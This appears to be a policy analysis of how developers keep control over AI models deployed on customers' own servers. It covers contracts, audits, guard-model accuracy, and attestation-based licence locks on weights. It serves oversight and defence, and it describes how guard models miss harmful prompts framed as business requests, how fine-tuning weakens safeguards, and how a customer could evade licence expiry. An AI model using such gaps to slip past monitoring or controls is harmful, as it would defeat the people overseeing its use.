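OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its safeguard requirements on a model's capabilities. The version that METR quoted in December 2025 requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. These must be in place before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold.

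Nothing in that rule limits it to models on OpenAI's servers, but some of the safeguards OpenAI uses, such as banning people who repeatedly try to get past its biological filters, work only on those servers. Before delivering such a model to a drug company's data centre, OpenAI would have to show, under its own rule, that the remaining safeguards were enough, including any the drug company ran itself.

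Cohere's release test doesn't raise this problem in the same way, because Cohere can check a model for regression from its predecessor whether the model will run on Cohere's servers or a bank's. If it runs on the bank's, Cohere relies on the bank's controls for what the test doesn't cover.

The table compares private deployments of the three companies' models with OpenAI's hosted service. It covers only their public safety documents, so contracts may require more from customers.

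| Developer | Who monitors use | Who responds to a problem | Evidence the developer asks customers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | The customer, as the framework makes explicit | The customer for misuse; Cohere supplies fixes for security flaws | No regular evidence; joint testing if the customer requests it |
| IBM | The customer in practice, though IBM's Seoul statement assigns no duty | The customer for misuse; IBM handles flaws that people report | No regular evidence; customers can report problems to technical support |
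| Mistral | The customer in practice, with optional tools from Mistral | The customer for misuse | No regular evidence of safe use; some customers must report leaked weights |
| OpenAI, hosted | OpenAI | OpenAI, which can change filters and ban users | Little needed for monitoring, since OpenAI can use its own records |

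## What do the contracts demand of customers, and would they reveal misuse?

Contracts give developers more power over private customers than the developers' safety documents suggest. Mistral can send auditors into a customer's offices once a year, and Cohere forbids customers to make malware or weapons with its models, wherever the models run. But the regular reports customers must send cover how much they use a model, not what they use it for. A developer would probably learn of misuse only from the customer, a victim or the police.

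These are standard terms. A large customer can negotiate its own, as the Pentagon has with AI developers, and the public rarely sees the negotiated terms.

### Mistral's terms for private customers

Mistral's terms for customers who run its products on their own infrastructure took effect on 25 March 2026 and supplement the customer's main agreement with the company (Mistral AI, 2026). The customer alone is responsible for configuring its machines, and Mistral's configuration advice is only a recommendation. These terms do not require the customer to keep logs of prompts or answers.

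Customers who pay for a limited number of seats, pages or nodes (the machines that run the software) must email Mistral a detailed count within five days of the end of each quarter. Mistral can tell from the count whether a customer owes it money, but an employee who wrote malware from a paid seat wouldn't change the count. Customers with no usage limit don't have to send one. Mistral also compiles aggregated or anonymised statistics on how customers use its products, but these wouldn't identify the employee either.

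Mistral can audit a customer at most once a year, with ten business days' notice. The customer must provide the relevant documents and give Mistral, or an outside auditor Mistral chooses, access to its premises and computer systems. Mistral keeps this right for a year after the agreement ends. The auditor can check compliance with the whole agreement, including any restrictions on how people may use the model.

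The remedies suggest that Mistral was thinking mainly of unpaid use. If an audit uncovers unauthorised use, Mistral can charge the customer the fees it should have paid or order it to destroy unauthorised copies. A customer that has broken the agreement also pays for the audit. Mistral keeps any other remedies it has under the contract or the law, which might include suing.

Customers must notify Mistral immediately if they know or suspect that someone has gained unauthorised access to its products or weights. They must say when it happened, which product it affected, how serious it was and what they are doing about it. They must also take any steps Mistral reasonably requests to minimise damage "to Mistral AI". This clause mainly protects a trade secret. It also benefits the public, because a thief with the weights could run the model without any contract. But an employee who logs in normally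 and then misuses the model hasn't gained unauthorised access, so the clause wouldn't require the customer to report it.

### Which of Mistral's rules on use apply?

Most of Mistral's list of forbidden uses doesn't bind private customers. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), which took effect on 28 November 2025, bans phishing, child sexual abuse material and content related to weapons development, among other things. The policy doesn't cover products that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, or Mistral's open-source models.

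That exclusion was still in place in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments*. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026) found that an update on 3 September changed the page's layout but not the policy's scope. By then the policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, also banned creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities. That ban was not in the November text, and private customers are exempt from it too.

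Mistral may have an ordinary commercial reason for the exclusion. The policy forbids content related to warfare and to running energy, transport or water infrastructure, which would rule out much of what a defence ministry or a power company wants from a private model. This would explain why Mistral exempts private customers from those rules, but not why it also exempts them from the rules on phishing and child abuse material.

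Other agreements fill part of the gap. Private customers who use Mistral's audio products must follow the Usage Policy, and their terms specifically forbid fraud and cloning a voice without consent. The first requirement is odd because the policy itself excludes these customers, but the specific bans are clear without it.

Customers who buy through a cloud provider or reseller face broader restrictions. Under Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), they may not use the products in ways that break the law, infringe other people's rights or violate Mistral's policies. They also may not bypass moderation mechanisms. Yet the terms also cover customers who turn off the output filters Mistral provides for some products, making those customers solely responsible for what the model then produces.

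Mistral's Commercial Terms cover customers who buy directly from the company. ConductAtlas quotes the version of 25 September 2026, under which the customer is "solely responsible" for activities connected with its infrastructure and must comply with export controls and sanctions. The contract also determines whether Mistral has any right to intervene if, for example, a customer's employee uses the model for fraud.

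Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) set stricter duties for customers using models with systemic risk. These customers must give Mistral relevant information on request, cooperate on safety measures, and report a serious incident within 48 hours of learning about it. Mistral can withdraw the model if it decides that a systemic risk has become unacceptable. ConductAtlas found the reporting and cooperation duties still in the version of 25 September 2026.

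Of all Mistral's terms, these most clearly protect the public, but they don't currently apply to models such as Medium 3.5, which Mistral doesn't classify as having systemic risk. In its terms, Mistral also tells customers not to report serious incidents involving its products directly to AI regulators unless the law requires it. Mistral may simply want to avoid conflicting reports, but regulators would then depend on Mistral to tell them about any incident the customer had no legal duty to report.

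### What Cohere and IBM require

Cohere applies its list of forbidden uses to customers who run its models privately. Its Usage Policy, last updated in November 2024, covers all its products, including software, and bans hacking, phishing, malware and activities related to making or selling weapons. Under a licence updated on 20 July 2026, the policy binds clients who buy through a resale partner, whether they run the products on their own premises or in a private cloud. Customers who buy directly may have different terms.

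These clients must fill in Cohere's usage report, which doesn't require confidential information from their prompts or outputs. They must also let Cohere, its partner or an independent auditor inspect their use of the products after ten days' notice, to check compliance with the licence, which includes the Usage Policy. The audit clause doesn't limit Cohere to one audit a year.

Clients also give Cohere a legal right to access their prompts to check compliance with the policy. When the model runs on a bank's own servers, Cohere has no technical way to access the prompts without the bank's help. The right could still matter during an audit, because the bank would find it harder to argue that its prompts were off limits.

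Cohere can restrict, suspend or terminate access "if we learn" of a violation. The licence is revocable, and clients have to destroy, return or delete Cohere's products when Cohere asks. Cohere has to find out about a violation before it can use these broad powers. The policy asks anyone who becomes aware of one to notify Cohere immediately, but the wording ("please notify us") reads more like a request than a duty.

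Cohere has imposed a firmer duty on customers who use its models through a partner such as Microsoft. Cohere (2025) required them to report a user's breach immediately and follow Cohere's instructions, which could include cutting off that user. Cohere could also have the partner suspend a customer that failed to fix a serious breach within 14 days, or sooner if there was a risk of irreparable harm. Cohere (2026) has since updated those terms. The list of client responsibilities in the July 2026 licence for private deployments contains no similar duty to report. This seems backwards, because Cohere most needs customers' reports when no partner has access to the running model.

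IBM gives up most of these powers when it publishes a model. It releases Granite under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't list forbidden uses or require usage reports or audits. A company that downloads Granite and uses it for fraud doesn't breach the licence, so IBM can't end the licence over it. Paying customers have separate agreements with IBM, which may add restrictions and audits. Judging by IBM's answers to the Stanford center, these agreements don't give IBM the customers' usage data.

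### Which clauses protect the public?

The table sorts the main clauses by the interest they chiefly serve. Some serve more than one.

| Clause | What the developer receives | When | What the developer can do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: usage count | Number of seats, pages or nodes | Every quarter, if the contract limits usage | Charge for extra use | Revenue |
| Mistral: audit | Documents and access to systems | At most once a year, after ten business days | Charge fees, order the destruction of copies or use other legal remedies | Revenue |
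| Mistral: security notice | Details of exposed products or weights | Immediately, once the customer knows or suspects | Request steps to limit the damage | Secrets |
| Mistral: serious incidents | A report on the incident | Within 48 hours of the customer learning of it, for systemic-risk models | Inform regulators, request safety measures or withdraw the model | The public |
| Cohere: usage report | Usage information without confidential client data | The clause sets no date | Check use against what the client bought | Revenue |
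| Cohere: audit | Information about the client's use | After ten days' notice | Enforce the licence, including the Usage Policy | Revenue and the public |
| Cohere: Usage Policy | Nothing, unless someone reports a violation | The policy asks for immediate notice | Restrict, suspend or terminate access | The public |

Mistral's revenue clause requires a count every quarter, so Mistral can notice if one is missing and ask for it. But if a customer doesn't report misuse, Mistral can't tell from the silence whether there was any.

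### Six weeks of misuse after an audit

Suppose a bank runs Mistral Medium 3.5 on its own servers and pays for 500 seats. Mistral finishes an audit on 1 May and finds nothing wrong. On 2 May, an employee with a valid login starts using the model to write phishing emails and malware for attacks on other companies, and continues until 12 June.

Mistral next receives the bank's usage count. The quarter ends on 31 July and the bank has until 5 August to report, 54 days after the employee stopped. The count shows 500 seats, as before. The bank has had no reason to send a security notice, because the employee was allowed to use the model and didn't copy the weights. The 48-hour rule doesn't apply to Medium 3.5.

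Mistral might find evidence at its next audit, but the logs may be gone by then. The clause allows one audit "per year" without specifying when the year starts. If Mistral has to wait twelve months, it can't return until the following May, almost eleven months after the misuse ended. If the limit applies to calendar years, it could return in January. A bank that deletes its logs after 90 days would have erased the last of the evidence by 10 September, before either date. Even if the logs survived, the auditor would have to look for misuse as well as unpaid seats. Mistral would then have to show that the employee's actions broke the bank's agreement, even though the Usage Policy doesn't apply.

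The bank's security team or a colleague of the employee is more likely to discover the misuse. A victim might also trace a phishing email back to the bank. If that happens on 20 June and the bank investigates and dismisses the employee, Mistral's terms for customer infrastructure don't require the bank to tell Mistral about any of it. ConductAtlas describes a web form that Mistral introduced in June 2026 for reporting violations. The victim could fill it in, but the policy behind the form doesn't cover the bank's copy of the model.

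If the bank had bought a Cohere model through a reseller, the employee would have broken the Usage Policy on the first day, and Cohere wouldn't have known either. But if the victim had contacted Cohere on 20 June, Cohere could have given notice that day and started an audit on 30 June, while the bank still had all its logs. Mistral has already used its audit for the year, so the audit clause wouldn't entitle it to another so soon. It could still ask the bank to cooperate or rely on other legal rights.

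### The case for relying on contracts

Contracts may be more useful for giving customers a reason to prevent misuse themselves than for alerting the developer, which is the role the example gives them. The July 2026 licence requires customers to cover Cohere's losses from outside claims when their use of its products results in death, injury or damage. Mistral's Commercial Terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, require customers to cover claims arising from breaches of those terms. Such clauses give a bank's lawyers good reason to insist on logs and access controls.

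How much a customer could owe Mistral depends on how it bought the model. The Commercial Terms cap each side's total liability at what the customer paid Mistral over the previous twelve months. If a bank paid €300,000 a year, it would owe Mistral no more than that, however costly the attack was, unless an exception applied. The terms for customers who buy through partners don't cap liability for breaking the restrictions on use. In both cases, the contract wouldn't limit a victim's claim against the bank, because the victim isn't a party to it.

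A bank probably cares more about its reputation than about anything it might owe Mistral, since a public scandal could drive away customers and prompt its regulator to step in. Fear of scandal encourages the bank to prevent misuse, but can also encourage it to keep quiet about any misuse it discovers. A clause that makes the customer pay for harm doesn't help the developer learn about the harm, and may make the customer less willing to report it.

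Vetting lets the developer turn away some dangerous customers before delivering anything. Cohere's resale licence forbids use from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Clients may use the products only for internal business, through their own employees and contractors, and may not pass them on. A private customer of Mistral needs an order form that names the products it may use.

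A developer that vets a well-run bank still learns little about someone the bank hires two years later. The developer could ask to see a customer's monitoring system before delivering the model, but neither the standard terms nor Cohere's framework makes this a condition of sale. Vetting is also less effective when the developer publishes the same model. Mistral's licence for Medium 3.5 lets people redistribute the weights, so a buyer that Mistral turned away could probably get a copy elsewhere.

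Termination is the most serious threat a developer can make. Mistral AI's terms for customers who buy through partners let it suspend access if continued use could harm "anyone else", which gives it clear grounds to act for the public's benefit. But when the products run on the customer's own hardware, the customer has to carry out the suspension. Either side can also end the agreement if the other commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days of written notice. The customer then has to stop using the products, destroy every copy (including customised versions), and certify within seven days that it has done so.

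If the customer bought through a reseller and runs the model itself, Mistral can send an independent auditor to check that it destroyed the copies. Mistral must give 30 business days' notice, or about six weeks. If the customer used the full 30 days before termination and Mistral announced the audit only after receiving the certificate, 79 days could pass between Mistral's first complaint and the inspection. Mistral could shorten this by giving notice earlier. It also watermarks each copy it supplies to customers who hold the weights. The watermark lets Mistral trace the copy but doesn't give it access to the copy or the customer's data.

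An honest bank would probably comply long before these deadlines, because it wants the next model and answers to a regulator. But a dishonest customer could sign the certificate and keep a copy of the model running. Contracts are therefore much better suited to dealing with misuse by one employee of an honest customer than misuse by the customer itself.

Developers could fairly easily improve the terms by requiring customers to keep logs for a set period and report confirmed serious misuse, and by reserving the right to an extra audit when they have evidence of harm. Mistral already requires incident reports for systemic-risk models, and Cohere has required customers of partner-hosted models to report breaches.

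Mistral can change its terms for customer infrastructure with 30 days' notice, but a customer that objects to a harmful change can keep the old terms for up to twelve months. ConductAtlas reports that Mistral removed a similar option from its Commercial Terms in September 2026. Under those terms, customers who object to most changes now have to stop using the products before the new version takes effect.

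Some customers would resist a duty to report misuse. A report could reveal confidential work or help someone sue them, and a ministry that chose private deployment to stay independent might not want to tell a foreign company about its security failures. A developer could reduce these worries by asking for a short description of the incident without the prompts. Even then, the reporting period would start only when the customer noticed the misuse, and a customer that kept no logs might never notice.

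## How well can a customer's own controls replace the developer's?

A careful customer can do a lot to detect misuse by tying every prompt to a named employee, recording the answers and running a guard model on its own servers. It also knows its staff far better than the developer does. These controls may work as well as anything the developer could do against an employee who uses the model for fraud. They are much less effective against someone who disguises a request for help with a weapon as ordinary work, and they fail completely if the people running them are the ones misusing the model.

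### From login to log

Suppose an analyst at a bank signs in to a privately deployed model with a work account. The bank's identity system identifies the analyst to the software, and permissions limit what the model can do for that person. The model might be able to search the analyst's client files but not the payroll, and to draft a payment but not send it.

The prompt then passes through a gateway, a program that sits between users and the model. Cloud APIM's *Moderation model* documents one such gateway, which joins all the text in a request, sends it to a moderation model, and refuses the request if that model flags any category of harm.

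The gateway is also a good place to keep a log. To be useful in an investigation, each entry should show the employee, the time, the model version, the prompt, any documents or tools the model used, the answer and the guard model's verdict. The bank has to close every other route to the model, or an engineer with access to the server could send it prompts directly and leave no record. For the same reason, the people who administer the model shouldn't be able to edit the log.

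A complete log is risky to keep because it gathers confidential material from every department in one place, so a cautious legal team has a reason to delete it early. The gateway also doesn't record AI tools that staff use without permission, which is why InfoQ's *Governing AI in the Cloud* recommends that companies find this "shadow AI".

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

IBM's Granite Guardian is a language model trained to judge whether a text presents a specified risk. Its prompt includes a description of its job, the text to check and a definition of one risk. It answers yes or no, and the probability it gives to "yes" and to "no" indicates how confident it is.

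*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM trained the model of that name. Three people independently labelled each of 7,000 pairs of prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. People then labelled 1,000 more examples, which the team chose because early versions of the model classified them with low confidence. The team also added artificial examples, including harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to smash a ball in tennis.

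Granite Guardian's standard risk categories include violence, sexual content, unethical behaviour and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). None is specifically about biological weapons or cyberattacks, but the general "harm" category would cover some requests of both kinds, and customers can write their own risk definitions. On tests of harmful content, the model scored an AUC of 0.871, which means it would rate a randomly chosen harmful text as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one about 87% of the time.

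Mistral's Shieldstral, which customers can run only on their own machines, takes a similar approach. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, explain how the software turns the model's answer to a customer's question into a score:

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. By default, a score above 0.5 counts as a violation. A customer can raise that threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the model will then miss more harmful texts.

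Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* advises customers to check text against one rule at a time. A bank with ten rules and 100,000 prompts a day would therefore run a million checks a day, unless it asked only one broad question about whether the text was unsafe. Cost shouldn't be a major obstacle, because the model fits on a single graphics chip with 16 GB of memory.

Mistral's older moderation models ran only on its own servers. According to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the current hosted version scores text against fixed categories, and customers can set a threshold for each. The categories include "dangerous" and "criminal", but none is specific to weapons of mass destruction. The built-in guardrails check only the prompt, so a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question gets through unless the customer sends the answer for a separate check.

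Guard models have so far mostly checked single messages. Granite Guardian can also check the calls an AI agent makes to other software, and IBM says this tests whether the calls are valid and free of invented information. That would catch an agent that made up an account number, but not a long series of valid calls that added up to an attack.

### How often guard models are right

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models that anyone can download on 1,445 prompts, about two thirds of them harmful. The table shows four of the models. Accuracy is the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that a model classified correctly.

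| Guard model | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Accuracy on published prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 82.0% | 8.8% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 77.1% | 12.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 32.2% | 4.1% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 21.8% | 2.7% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

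The last two columns matter most to a customer. Young wrote 145 new prompts for the study, nearly all of them harmful, and every model did worse on them than on prompts from public collections. The models may have seen the public prompts, or similar ones, in training. The models did especially badly on harmful requests that Young had framed as company business, getting 97% of them wrong. There were only 28 such requests, but a dishonest employee's prompts would probably look like them.

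Some of this drop may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. In one of Young's examples, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to the supplier database. A guard model given only this message has little basis for blocking it, but the company could check whether the supplier exists.

IBM's Granite Guardian models did better on GuardBench, a comparison by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, where they took six of the top ten places, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. On unfamiliar safety tests, the newer version 4.1 scored 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for version 3.3 (IBM Research, 2026). But version 4.1 is much better at following instructions with several conditions, which should help customers who write their own rules.

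Shieldstral was released after Young's study. Calvi and colleagues report that it averaged an F1 of 84.9% across text safety tests, level with an OpenAI guard model almost seven times its size. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the model flags. On the Aegis v2 validation data, Shieldstral had a precision of 89.7% and a recall of 86.4%.

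About one in ten of Shieldstral's flags was a false alarm on the tested texts (a precision of 89.7%), but the share would be much higher in an office, where nearly all texts are harmless. Together with the model's overall accuracy of 87.7%, these figures imply that about 52% of the tested texts were harmful and that Shieldstral wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless ones, close to Granite Guardian's 12%.

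### Ten malicious prompts among 100,000

Suppose a firm's staff send 100,000 prompts a day, of which ten are malicious. If Granite Guardian performs as it did in Young's test, the daily totals are:

- malicious prompts flagged: 10 × 0.771 = 7.7
- harmless prompts flagged: 99,990 × 0.12 = 11,999
- all flags for each malicious prompt caught: 12,007 ÷ 7.7 = about 1,560

Reviewing every flag at one minute each would take 200 hours a day, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts. If the gateway blocked every flagged prompt instead, it would refuse 12% of the firm's legitimate requests, and many employees would go back to the AI tools on their phones.

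Young's harmless prompts came mainly from a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. Routine requests, such as tidying a spreadsheet, would probably cause fewer false alarms, so the next table keeps the detection rate fixed and varies the false alarm rate. This makes the lower rows look better than they should, because a customer that raised its threshold to reduce false alarms would also catch fewer malicious prompts.

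| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Flags per malicious prompt caught | Review time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 11,999 | 1,560 | 200 hours |
| 1% | 1,000 | 131 | 17 hours |
| 0.05% | 50 | 7.5 | 1 hour |

The bottom row is roughly what Anthropic achieves on its own service. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refuses 0.05% of production queries. A lightweight check follows every exchange as the model writes its answer, and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. This adds 3.5% to the computing needed, compared with 150% for an earlier design that ran a full classifier on every exchange. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the guard models in Young's test, because Anthropic's classifiers look for a narrower range of harms, mainly related to weapons. A customer that holds the weights could still build its own two-stage system,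 but it would find it harder to match Anthropic's knowledge of real attacks.

Firms that do specialist science would have more trouble replacing the developer's controls. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's system wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary chemistry questions but 26% of expert ones. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. At the 26% rate, a drug company whose chemists sent 10,000 expert questions a day would get 2,600 false alarms a day and need chemists to review them.

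A firm can greatly reduce its review work by counting flags per person. Suppose the 100,000 prompts come from 5,000 employees who send 20 each, and all ten malicious prompts come from one of them. At Granite Guardian's rates, a typical employee would get two or three false flags a day, while the malicious one would get about nine flags. If false flags fell at random, only about seven innocent employees would get eight or more. The firm could then look closely at around eight people instead of 12,000 prompts.

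False alarms cluster around certain kinds of work. The fraud team would be on the list every day because its job is to read about fraud, but the firm knows who is on that team and can compare its members with each other. This method is much less useful against an employee who sends one malicious prompt a week.

### Safety Modes and fine-tuning

Cohere's customers can also change how the model itself behaves by choosing a strict or contextual Safety Mode. Cohere's *Safety Modes* explains that each mode adds an instruction before the conversation. The strict mode's instruction, for example, tells the model not to explain how to carry out illegal or regulated activities. If someone asks for the gory details of how people died of the plague, the model refuses in strict mode and explains the history in contextual mode.

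Cohere's software uses contextual mode whenever a request includes documents or tools, even if the customer has chosen another mode. This matters for private customers, who mainly want a model that can work with their own files. A company that chose "strict" for its whole workforce would lose that setting for any request that included a contract. Cohere also warns that the modes are not optimised for its Command A Reasoning model when reasoning is on.

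Customers cannot turn off Safety Modes in newer Cohere models, and Cohere says its protections against content that endangers children are always active. But a mode is only an instruction to the model, so its effect depends on safety training, which fine-tuning can weaken.

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured this loss by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public set of everyday instructions. Afterwards, the model answered 31.8% of harmful test requests harmfully, up from 5.5%. That model is now very old, and newer ones may hold up better. Young cites more recent work which found that safeguards can degrade when the customer's data closely resembles the developer's safety training data. Customers rarely see that safety data, so they can't easily predict how much their own fine-tuning will weaken the safeguards.

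Customers can measure how their changes affect a model's safety by running the same safety test before and after. IBM's customers could use AttaQ, a public set of prompts on which IBM has required an average score of at least 0.8, or 80 out of 100, before releasing a model. IBM's *Granite* gives the 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 a score of 81.19 out of 100, so a drop of 1.2 points would put a customer's copy below IBM's own minimum.

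A separate guard model offers some protection here because fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the guard, so the customer can still use it to check prompts.

### What the customer knows

The same text can be routine from one person and a warning sign from another. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of text that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. A developer with millions of users has to guess who is asking. A customer such as a bank can look up the employee's role, ask their manager what they were working on, and compare the usage log with their email and building-access records. It can also limit each department to the few tasks it needs, which a public chatbot cannot do.

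This knowledge helps most with fraud, data theft and harassment, which companies have long dealt with, and much less with biological weapons. A customer can write its own question for Shieldstral, but somebody at the bank would have to know what to ask. Even if the guard model flagged an answer, a compliance officer probably couldn't tell whether it was textbook biology or a step towards a weapon. Large developers employ or consult people who can, and governments share their findings with some of these developers.

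A customer also sees only the requests on its own systems, so it can't compare an odd one with similar requests at other companies, as a developer hosting the model for all of them could.

Because the customer owns all of these controls, its administrators can switch off the guard model, delete the logs or start a second copy of the model with no gateway in front of it. If the customer were a hostile government department or a front company, none of the controls in this section would help unless the developer had built in something the customer couldn't remove.

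### Do firms actually use these controls?

Cohere rated malicious use as unlikely because of the controls that businesses "typically" have. Most large companies have rules for work computers and some way to enforce them, but the evidence on controls specific to AI is less encouraging.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach and found that 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Of those with a policy, only 34% regularly checked for unapproved AI. Among the organisations whose AI models or applications had been breached, 97% lacked proper AI access controls. These figures probably overstate the problem, because IBM sells security products and organisations that have just had a breach are likely to be worse protected than most. Even so, they give little support for assuming that a given customer is monitoring its model.

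Banks are better organised, at least formally. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 84% had someone accountable for their approach to AI. But 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought it from other companies. None of these figures shows how many firms log their prompts, or how many have someone read the logs.

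In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, SR 11-7, that shaped how banks manage models, though they wrote it with other dangers in mind. The agencies asked banks to list their models, including any bought from outside, have independent staff test and challenge them, and monitor their performance. A bank that followed this guidance for its private language model would know which version it was running and would test it again after fine-tuning, which would fix some of the problems described above.

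The guidance was mainly about bad decisions, such as a bank lending too much because its credit model was wrong. Its warning about "misused" models referred to models that a bank relied on for the wrong purpose, not to an employee using one to write malware. It also defined a model as a method for producing quantitative estimates, which fits a credit score much better than a chatbot. It did not call for banks to log every prompt or tell a developer about misuse. Other rules on record-keeping and cybersecurity may require some of those logs, and a bank's supervisor can ask to see them. A small biotechnology company running the same model on its own servers may have no such supervisor.

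## Can technical measures preserve some developer control over a delivered model?

A developer can build in a lock that the customer's administrators can't remove. The developer encrypts the weights before delivery, releases the key only to a machine running software it has approved, and can later refuse to renew the key. Google offers a version of its Gemini model that runs on a customer's own server and shuts down if the server loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes. Such a lock lets the developer control whether the model runs and what software surrounds it, but it doesn't let the developer see what anyone uses the model for. Companies promote these locks mainly as a way to protect trade secrets and private data.

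### From encrypted file to running model

A computer normally has to decrypt an encrypted file to use it, which leaves a readable copy in memory that the machine's administrator can take. Confidential computing prevents this. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the processor encrypts the memory of one protected area and keeps the keys inside the chip, so neither the operating system nor the administrator can read that memory. Recent data-centre GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of a language model's arithmetic, can extend the protected area to the model itself.

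The developer, who may be thousands of miles away, still needs evidence that the customer's server has a protected area and that the right software is running in it. Remote attestation provides this evidence. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a blueprint for delivering proprietary models to customers' sites, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* breaks the process into twelve steps. The main ones are:

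1. The developer packages the software that runs the model, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy on which software and hardware may receive the key.
2. When the customer's server starts, the processor takes a measurement of the software it loads. A measurement is a short digital fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the software produces a different one.
3. A checking service sends the server a fresh random number. The chips sign their measurements together with that number, which stops anyone from replaying an old answer.
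4. The service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware or disabled security features.
5. If everything matches, a key server sends the key through a secure channel into the protected area.
6. The software decrypts the weights there and starts answering prompts.

The customer's staff can restart the server or switch it off, but they can't read the weights. If they load different software, the server fails attestation and doesn't receive the decryption key. NVIDIA calls attestation "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable". A dishonest customer could still certify that it had destroyed its copies and keep one, but after the next restart it couldn't use that copy without a key.

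### Guard models, expiry dates and usage totals

The same process could force a customer to use a guard model. The developer would put the guard in the same package as the main model, so that removing it changed the measurement. An administrator could then not switch off the guard or start a second copy of the model without one. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* already requires new measurements and approval when someone updates the software that serves the model. The customer would also need the developer's approval for its own changes, possibly including each fine-tuned version of the model.

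The developer can make a licence expire by no longer releasing the key. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a model whose key the provider has disabled fails the next time it starts. A model already running may continue, since NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. A customer could therefore keep a withdrawn model running for months by never restarting the server. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) instead recommends a "renewable lease", which ends when the machine can no longer supply fresh evidence that it is in an approved state.

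The software in the protected area could also count prompts, tokens and guard-model flags, then sign the totals. The developer could trust these totals more than figures the customer emailed, because the signature would show which program had produced them. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* describes collecting figures on speed, errors and capacity without recording prompts or answers. If the customer blocked the report, the developer could withhold the next licence. Even totals can be sensitive, though, since a defence ministry might not want a foreign company to know that its use of the model had tripled overnight.

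### A hospital with a 30-day licence

Suppose a hospital runs a model on an air-gapped server to summarise patient notes. The server can't contact the developer, so the hospital needs a key store on its own premises, an arrangement described in another version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, it also has to store in advance the reference data for checking the GPUs.

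The developer issues licences that expire after 30 days. The key store has to be a sealed device with a clock that the hospital can't turn back, because an administrator who could change the date or the key-release policy could keep a licence valid indefinitely. Five days before each expiry, a technician takes a signed usage report out of the hospital and brings back the next licence.

The developer can see from the report which version is running, whether the guard model is in place, and how many prompts it has flagged. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, the monthly total is about 600. An employee who sends one malicious prompt a day would add about 23 flags if the guard caught 77% of them, as Granite Guardian did in Young's test. Chance would typically move the total by about 24, so the developer would not notice the extra flags.

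A report that listed flags by user, with code numbers in place of names, would be much more useful. The average user would have 1.2 flags and the malicious one more than 20. The developer could ask the hospital to look into that user without learning who it was or reading a single prompt.

Withdrawal is slow. If the developer decides to withdraw the model one day after issuing a licence, the hospital can still run it for 34 days, four on the old licence and 30 on the new one. The table shows how long the model keeps running after the developer decides to withdraw it, assuming that the hospital refuses to switch it off and that each new licence arrives five days before the old one expires.

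| Licence length | Renewals a year | Average wait | Longest wait | Longest wait with 14 days' grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 52 | 8.5 days | 12 days | 26 days |
| 30 days | 12 | 20 days | 35 days | 49 days |
| 180 days | 2 | 95 days | 185 days | 199 days |

The air-gapped site in the earlier example ran a flawed model for 130 days while waiting for a fix. A 30-day licence would have stopped that model within 35 days, even if the site's operators had ignored every warning.

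Renewal could also fail when nobody wants to withdraw the model, because the technician is ill, the two sides are arguing over a bill, or the developer has gone bankrupt. When the licence runs out, the server erases the key and the model stops. Doctors who use it to draft discharge letters then have to write the letters themselves, and some patients go home late. A patient could be hurt if nurses rely on it to spot dangerous drug combinations.

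Ordinary maintenance can cause the same problem. Under NVIDIA's design, an outage in the key store or expired reference data stops the model from starting. Emergency access doesn't override the developer's policy. An engineer who replaces an approved component during an emergency may get the server running again, but it won't receive the key until someone has reviewed and registered the new measurement.

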